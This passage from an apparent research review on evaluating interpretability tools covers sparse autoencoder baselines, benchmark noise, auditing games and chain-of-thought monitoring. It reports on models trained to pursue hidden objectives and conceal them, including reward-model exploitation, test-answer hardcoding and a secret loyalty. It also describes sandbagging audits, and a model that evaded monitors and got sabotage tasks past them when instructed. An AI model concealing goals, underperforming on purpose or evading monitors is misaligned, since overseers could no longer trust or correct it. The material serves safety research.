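| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
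| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder, which did best overall, is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the baseline can still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the sparse probing score to 0.64. These results support their argument better than the headline figures do.

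The claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is still too strong. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, tuned to have the same number of active features as a trained one. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE, scoring 0.29 against 0.70 on causal editing and 0.69 against 0.79 on interpretability. These measures can therefore show that an SAE has learned something, but a good score is weak evidence that its individual directions are the right ones.

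Chanin's random SAE also gives a more realistic baseline than guessing, which scores 0.5. On sparse probing with five features per concept, the random SAE scored 0.74 and the trained SAE scored 0.86. Comparing the trained SAE with guessing would therefore greatly overestimate how much it had learned.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend comparing new SAE designs with all three baselines, trained on the same data with the same settings and scored on the measures used to support the claim. They also advise using several random seeds and looking at each measure separately, since an SAE can beat the baselines on one measure but not on another.

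### Planted ground truth

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers build artificial data from known ones. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs with room for exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, and compared each original direction with the closest learned one.

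When all the planted features were equally common, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a learned direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic setting, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%.

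An SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features, because different sets of directions can produce the same activations. Suppose the true features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and an activation contains 3 of the first and 2 of the second. An SAE that has learned $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ can rebuild $(3, 2)$ exactly, with strengths of about 3.5 and 0.7, but neither of its directions has a cosine above 0.71 with a true feature. It also uses no more features than the correct answer does, and its strengths add up to less (about 4.2 against 5), so a sparsity penalty would favour the wrong directions. The penalty would favour the true features if one of them were absent or much weaker than the other. For $(3, 1)$, the strengths add up to 4 with the true features and about 4.2 with the wrong directions.

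In the realistic setting, the SAEs also recovered mostly the common features, because missing a rare one adds little to the average error. The most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three per million, so missing one of the rarest adds about 1/20,000 as much to the average error as missing one of the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which keeps exactly 20 features for every activation. BatchTopK only has to average 20 over a batch, which leaves more freedom to find other solutions. This is plausible, but TopK also had the advantage of a limit set to the right number, which no one knows for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment, with 128 planted features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the limit rose from 20 to 50.

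On real activations, frozen versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the artificial data, but this doesn't quite follow. If the usual measures can't detect whether an SAE has recovered the true features, a near-tie on them can't show that TopK failed to do so. TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the simplest setup.

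Explained variance can also be misleading on real activations. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a few extremely large values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds 99% of the variance and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance, the SAE still explains 99.7% of the total. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

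The same direction distorts rankings of feature importance. TopK SAEs can build it from many different combinations of features, and the random seed determines which combination they learn. Removing one of these features upsets the balance among the rest and damages the model's predictions, which makes the feature look important. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. To correct this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred across seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

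### Measurement noise

A gap between a tool and its baseline means little if rerunning the test can change the score by as much. Chanin measured this variation for SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The larger the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, the further apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to distinguish them.

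The difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of one score, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,s$. If the true standard deviation were known, a 95% test would multiply this by 1.96. An estimate from only five runs is itself uncertain, so the test uses the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier to 2.78:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

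For sparse probing with one feature, $s$ is 0.009, so two SAEs need to differ by at least 0.035.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing (disentanglement score) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
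| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Averaging $S$ runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to $t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$. For three runs, the threshold is about $2.3s$, or 0.020 for sparse probing with one feature. Chanin gives $1.6s$, which follows from the formula only if the standard deviation is known exactly, so the larger figure is safer.

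In Korznikov and colleagues' headline result, the gap on sparse probing was 0.03, which would be too small to trust from single runs. They averaged three seeds, but the scores of their fully trained SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.026 across those seeds, and the difference was not significant. The two SAEs may still differ in quality, but the test could not distinguish them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it as evidence of learning.

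Comparing similar designs is even harder. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants from noise with any confidence, and four of those measured only reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

Two of the tests failed more basic checks. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a probe trained on lopsided data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, so that the probe can use gender to predict profession. Researchers remove the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of its lost accuracy on balanced data the probe regains. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses separate probes for four professions. Researchers remove the features that matter most to one probe, and the score is the damage to that probe minus the average damage to the other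 three.

Chanin tested both on artificial data with known features, which made it possible to build a perfect SAE. At the standard setting, which removes 10 features, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, SCR scores correlate at −0.64 with how well an SAE recovers the true features, so better SAEs tend to get worse scores. Chanin does not establish why, but a likely reason is that a good SAE needs only a few features for gender, and removing hundreds more takes away information that the profession probe needs.

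TPP scores at the standard setting of 10 features had essentially no correlation with true quality (−0.03). When the test used features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, the correlation should have been zero but was 0.42. On a real SAE, the average score at this setting was only 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.010. With 50 or more features removed, TPP scores fell during training for every SAE Chanin tried, as though training made them worse. Chanin advises against using either test.

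Sparse probing did better, and its scores generally rose with true quality, especially when the probe could use several features. But the scores hit a ceiling on the simplest artificial tasks, where nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 with 16 features, although their recovery of the planted features varied widely.

### Flaws in automated scoring of explanations

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers usually have one language model describe each feature and another score the descriptions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much these scores depend on choices that should not matter: the text collection, the random draw of example texts, the model writing the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores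 than the SAE's design did, for all four scoring methods and both models tested. For one method on the small model Pythia-160M, redrawing the examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

Some variation between text collections is legitimate, since a feature for programming syntax should score differently on Wikipedia and on code. But scores also disagreed between two general collections of web text, which specialisation can't easily explain. Average scores were fairly stable, so the problem is most serious for researchers who pick out individual features. For three of the four methods, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

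The test items can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored Neuronpedia results for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The scoring method was fuzzing, in which a model reads a description and a short text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Neuronpedia had cut its examples around the token where the feature was strongest, so that token was in the middle of 91.3% of the positive examples. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

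The exact figure is uncertain because Neuronpedia did not store the marks, and Chen had to reconstruct them from code whose version he inferred. If the marks on the negative examples were in random places, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only about half of the runs. A rule that just counts the marks scored 0.969, and this score does not depend on the marks' positions. Chen found no sign that the language models used the middle-token shortcut, though only 16 items per model could have revealed it. He also did not show that the shortcut changes which features score best.

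Researchers can easily check for this flaw by giving the scorer a different feature's description and seeing whether its score drops. Chen ran this check, on natural text cut at random points, with a method that predicts a feature's strength on each token. The correlation between predicted and true strengths was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the scorer was using the content of the descriptions.

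An accurate description of an SAE feature may cover when the feature is active but not what it adds to the activation. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, so that each feature wrote the wrong direction back into the model, the SAE's interpretability score remained 0.79, because the score doesn't depend on what features write. A researcher who plans to steer with a feature therefore needs to test its effect separately.

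### Simple competitors and the case for discovery

An SAE may pass all these checks and still be the wrong tool for a task. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on raw activations. According to Chanin's summary of their results, plain logistic regression on the activations did better with few examples, with wrong labels, and when the test data differed from the training data. SAE features might have been expected to help when data are scarce or unreliable, because each feature should already isolate something meaningful.

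The choice of baseline can change the result of such a comparison. Some studies had found that SAE classifiers beat classifiers trained on the activation at the last token, but a classifier limited to one token is at a disadvantage if the SAE classifier draws on the whole text. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, much of the SAE classifiers' apparent advantage disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary classifiers combine information from all the tokens too.

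Simple methods have also outperformed SAEs at steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, where directions made by subtracting average activations scored 84.5 and the same procedure using SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap, but the simple version is still worth trying first for anyone with labelled examples.

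Defenders of SAEs reply that the tools are better at suggesting concepts nobody had thought to look for than at detecting known ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues make this point briefly, citing Peng and colleagues (2025). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that generates hypotheses from its statistical requirements.

This defence is a good answer to Kantamneni and colleagues, but a weaker one to the random baselines. If a largely random SAE produces features as plausible as those of a trained SAE, many of the trained SAE's suggestions could be false leads. Chanin cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different seed. An unstable feature may still lead to a true hypothesis, but someone has to test that hypothesis by other means and on new data. The defence would be stronger if researchers counted how many suggestions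 pass such tests, both for trained SAEs and for a frozen baseline.

### Information that can be decoded and information the model uses

A probe or feature may beat every baseline and competitor and still describe something the model doesn't use. For example, if a user asks for 36 + 59 in Spanish, a probe can detect the language, even though the sum doesn't depend on it. Only an intervention can show whether the decoded information affects the answer.

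In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and ranked SAE features once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to that feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features that best matched the probe were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

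They then removed features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing features that ranked highly in both lists changed 13–27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's own score than the shared features did, even though removing them changed fewer of the model's answers.

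The shared features had a built-in advantage because Tiwari and colleagues had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The study also covers only one probe on one model. Its more useful finding is that considering each feature's activity as well as its direction produced a set that changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the features closest to the probe. This is a reason not to rely on a probe's weights alone to learn what it has detected in a model.

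Removing features didn't make the model honest, either. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model became more likely to say "False" whether or not the statement was true. If a study reported only the number of changed answers, readers could easily think it had found features that turn deception on or off.

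Interventions can mislead. For example, an ablation may have no effect because the model has other routes to the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and warns that it can leave several incompatible explanations that all fit the evidence. It proposes using more targeted interventions. If several explanations still fit after that, researchers should report all of them.

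The opposite error is to change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case that Makelov and colleagues identified in 2024, which a two-number activation can illustrate. Suppose the first number is 1 for one concept and −1 for another, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second number does control the answer, but it is 0 on all ordinary inputs. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, replacing the target run's value on that direction with the source run's:

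$$(-1, 0) + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} - \frac{-1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the answer changes. The direction also separates the two concepts perfectly, so a probe would seem to confirm the result. But the model never used this information before the patch. The researcher can catch the error by patching the two numbers separately. Copying the first has no effect on the answer, and copying the second changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs.

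## Testing whether tools still work on the largest models

Tiwari and colleagues tested their probe on a model with nine billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. To find out whether tools still work on the largest models, researchers look for tasks where a working tool would help someone reach a checkable answer.

### What gets harder as models grow

The compute needed to train SAEs rises quickly as models grow, and can rule them out altogether. An SAE with $m$ features for activations of length $d$ has about $2md$ weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. With 65,536 features and activations of length 4,096, that is about 540 million weights. If the activations are twice as long and researchers want 16 times as many features, it is 17 billion, for a single layer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models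 that deliberately underperform on tests didn't use SAEs, because training them for each model would have taken too long. The researchers later applied ready-made SAEs to two of the models, already knowing which models were underperforming, and still disagreed about whether the tool would have helped.

Some interpretability methods still work on large models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Activation patching and similar methods identified a small set of components that produce the answer's letter. Explaining what those components compute was harder, and the team's account remained incomplete despite a lot of work on this one narrow skill. Some of the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) seemed to pick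 out the "nth item in a list", but this only partly explained their behaviour when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

SAEs were meant to reduce that labour, but they miss features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. SAEs can miss a concept because it is rare. They can also miss one because of absorption, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, where a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one in some cases. For example, a feature for words starting with S might stay at zero on "snake" because the feature for snakes already carries that information. An auditor who finds no active "deception" feature therefore can't conclude that the model isn't representing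 deception.

The error that SAEs leave unexplained is also a problem on large models. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. This complicates interventions too. If researchers change the feature strengths from $z$ to $z'$ and feed the model the new reconstruction, they also delete the error, and the model may behave differently for that reason alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that keeps the error:

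$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and $D$ holds the features' directions, so only the edited features' contributions change.

Attribution graphs also produce results that are hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show the method at its best. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

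Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid some of this labour because their output is already prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them on two Haiku models and on the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus NLA explained less of the variance throughout training, but it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions recovered known information. The training budgets differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, but it does show that lower explained variance on a larger model doesn't necessarily make the descriptions less useful.

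Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue for avoiding the problem by making models readable from the start. Their company, Guide Labs, trains models whose predictions pass through a layer of human-readable concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, with a separate channel for everything else. As training compute increased a thousandfold, the loss in performance stayed small and constant, and the models' interpretability scores improved. However, Guide Labs was evaluating its own product on measures it chose, and the largest model has eight billion parameters. The approach also can't help anyone studying a model that someone else trained in the usual way.

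### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained some classifiers on raw activations and others on SAE features, then tested them on requests unlike the training data. Linear probes on raw activations were almost perfect. Classifiers limited to a few SAE features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new requests. Training the SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

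The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, though it still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring what a model represents. This was reasonable because Kantamneni and colleagues had also found that plain classifiers beat SAE features on data unlike the training data. Neither result shows whether SAEs can help find a problem that nobody has thought to label, which would have to be tested on a model with a hidden problem.

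### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group, the auditors, tries to discover it. Because the first group knows what the behaviour is, it can score the auditors and compare those who had a given tool with those who did not.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and tested whether auditors could find it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the design, the training text included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score answers during RLHF. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. Auditors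 had to work out that the model was acting this way to exploit the reward model's errors.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the game can't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. Later work by Bricken and colleagues suggests that the data mattered a lot. Automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model and failed with one trained on text that excluded those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first SAE was acting as an elaborate search engine for incriminating data.

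AuditBench replaces the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. It combines 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. None of the tools searched the training data.

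The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The best tool, which didn't read the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, had the target continue them as plain text and gave the agent all the results. The gains came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. On those models, the success rate was 86.6% with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger. Because these models were trained to continue documents, the tool may partly have been making them reproduce their training text.

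Tools that read or modified activations helped the agent on some models but made it less successful on others. They raised its average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and by 3.8 points on models trained on example conversations. Part of the problem was that the agent used the evidence poorly. When it investigated a model that cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the test answers, SAE features pointed to programming-problem formats, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty also made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. The SAEs, logit lens and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) used a fixed set of 50 general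 prompts, which may reveal little about a behaviour that appears only in a narrow context.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the reward-model game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the target and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained the NLA and a comparison SAE on generic text without the Oxford documents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with NLAs but no access to the training data found the motive in 12–15% of runs, while auditors without NLAs found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

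| Game | Auditor | Training data available | Success without the added tool | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | To the three winning teams | No comparison | Three of four teams, with several tools |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 agent | No | 35.5% | 58.0% with the best tool, which used only outputs |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent | No | Under 3% | 12–15% with an NLA |

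The rates in the table aren't comparable across rows. Recognising flattery within ten guesses is much easier than explaining dozens of quirks by a single motive, and the rows use different auditing agents.

The NLA result is the best evidence that reading activations can reveal something other methods miss, but it has weaknesses. The team trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work on this kind of model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the reward model, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team also changed the scoring rules to credit evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable because the old rules gave such evidence too little credit, but it favours auditors with NLAs.

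At a success rate of 12–15%, most audits fail. Ten independent runs would include at least one success 72–80% of the time. But in a real audit nobody knows the answer, so someone would have to recognise the one or two correct reports among the ten.

Whether NLAs helped also depended on which training data the auditors could search. When auditors could search the pretraining text, they often found the Oxford documents almost at once, and NLAs added nothing. They did worse with access to all the training data, because they looked mostly in material from later training stages, and NLAs helped in that case. An outside auditor of a closed model usually has no training data to search, so the result without data is more relevant to them.

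### Confabulation in written readings

Like an SAE, an NLA can mislead, and it can do so by writing detailed false statements. In one case, an NLA wrote that a prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these statements confabulations. To measure them, they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted each claim that the text could confirm or refute, and judged whether it was true and how specific it was.

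False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat as training continued. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA's output included a real source that the passage didn't mention.

The team also applied the NLA to the last ten tokens of each text and checked whether claims made at the final token had appeared at earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. A likely reason is that information about the text persists in the activations from token to token, while the NLA writes each description separately and would have to produce the same false detail again by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all claims are true, and that a true claim recurs at a neighbouring token 60% of the time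 and a false one 20% of the time. One recurrence then raises the chance that the claim is true to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. This calculation assumes independent errors. Neighbouring activations are similar and the same NLA reads them all, so it can repeat a mistake, and real repetitions will be weaker evidence than the example suggests.

A specific claim at a single token is therefore only a lead. Where the claim appears can also matter, so reading one token alone can mislead. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its NLA readings referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer. The team concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this by showing that the model had worked out its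 own answer before calling the tool and relied on that answer more than on the tool's result.

These error rates apply to claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model believes or intends may be more or less reliable, and there is no similar way to count their errors. Asking direct questions doesn't solve this. Rewording the question shifted the scores of the activation oracles the team trained by up to ten points, and a leading question gives an oracle material for a false answer.

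### The language-switching case

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a user who mentioned vodka. NLA readings described the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed the word to "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the readings referred to the right language well before the model used it, and almost never referred to other foreign languages.

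The fixation appeared early and persisted, which suggested a fault in the training data. The team suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, which would teach a model to guess the user's "real" language from slight cues. They looked for such examples and found them. This is much stronger confirmation than another NLA reading would be, because the examples exist independently of the NLA. Retraining the model without them would directly test whether they caused the behaviour.

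It is less clear that the NLA was necessary. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked each model ten times for five hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.1 put the malformed data among its first three guesses every time, and Opus 4.5 did so six times. The researchers knew the answer when they wrote the description, which may have made the cause easier to guess. Even so, anyone who asked a chatbot could apparently have come up with the idea. The NLA's more distinctive contribution was evidence for choosing this hypothesis over the others.

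### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Auditing games are only useful as tests if a planted behaviour is about as hard to find as one that develops by itself. There is good reason to think planted behaviours are often easier to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on narrow material. They ran each model and its original on random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "Culinary". An agent given this information did more than twice as well at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat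 with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the planted behaviour less well.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, varied the training method while keeping the behaviour about equally strong. They built 61 models with about one billion parameters, using seven methods to plant quirks such as a preference for Italian food. The same quirk could be easy or hard to read depending on the method, and no simple ranking of the methods held across quirks and tools. Models that acquired the quirk during an ordinary training stage, from data altered to include it, were often among the hardest to read. Models that learned it by imitating another quirky model were generally harder still. The success rate in an auditing game therefore depends partly on how the target model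 was trained.

Sheshadri and colleagues accept that narrow fine-tuning may make the behaviours in their models too easy to find. They respond by testing tools on many kinds of target, since nobody knows which kind best represents a future frontier model. Planted behaviours can also still help rule tools out. If they are easier to find than natural ones, a tool that misses them is unlikely to find natural ones, though finding them doesn't show that the tool would work on natural ones.

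Karvonen and colleagues studied natural behaviours by searching the responses of ordinary models for odd behaviour and editing the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but only once when they were named "a" and "b". An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 then read a transcript and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

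None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the agent's AUROC (the chance that it rates a random true claim above a random false one) by between −0.012 and +0.004, with no change distinguishable from zero. The readings usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but the NLA readings contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. A planted secret can stand out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt and the auditor needs to know which part mattered. Several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles and NLAs, which makes this negative result more credible.

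The test covers only models of 8 and 27 billion parameters. It excludes steering and patching, because an agent that could intervene would effectively be running the experiment it was supposed to predict. It also includes only behaviours that a change of prompt can explain, but auditors most need interpretability tools where no such check exists, for instance to learn whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a warning about those cases, though a tool that fails to predict the effects of prompt edits could still detect such a suspicion.

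## Defining internal planning and setting up a test for it

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the important steps appear in the text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor this way than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes got sabotage tasks past OpenAI's internal monitors.

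These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, so they aren't evidence that Astra forms secret plans on its own. OpenAI also found it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. But a clean chain of thought is now weaker evidence of good behaviour, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that examine more than the chain of thought. New architectures could add to the problem. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning becomes completely opaque.

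Researchers have used the word "plan" for quite different things, so whether a model can plan without writing anything down depends partly on the definition.

### Definitions of planning

The weakest criterion is that someone can decode later text from an earlier activation. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Future Lens*, though they did not call it planning. They took the activation at a single position in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and inserted it into an unrelated prompt optimised for the purpose. They then checked whether the model continued as it had in the original text. For example, an activation from "Madison Square Garden is located in" might encode "York" as well as "New". At some middle layers, the method recovered the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only how often tokens follow one another.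 Its accuracy was 95% where GPT-J's confidence in the next token was at least 90%, but only 26% where that confidence was below 30%. Later text was therefore easiest to decode where it was easy to predict anyway.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from the end of a prompt to predict properties of the whole response, such as its length or which animal would appear in a story. If a probe did clearly better than chance, they concluded that the model had planned its response, though they left open whether the activations influenced what it wrote.

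A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on shows why decoding a future output isn't enough to establish planning. Because the sequence is regular, a probe can always predict the number four steps later by finding the current number and adding 8, so when the model has just written 4, the probe correctly predicts 12. But the model only has to add 2 to the last number at each step, and it may have no representation of 12 until it gets there.

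*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) also has this problem. It had two models write long lists of guesses at people's heights, and if earlier activations predicted later guesses, it counted this as evidence of planning. The predictions improved as the lists grew, and for one model the explained variance approached 100%. The prompt asked for guesses at randomly chosen people, but the models always chose their most likely token, so they could have settled into a pattern that made later numbers easy to predict. The analysis also fitted only 69 sequences at each position, using activations thousands of numbers long. With so few sequences and such long activations, a close fit is weaker evidence than accurate predictions for new sequences would be.

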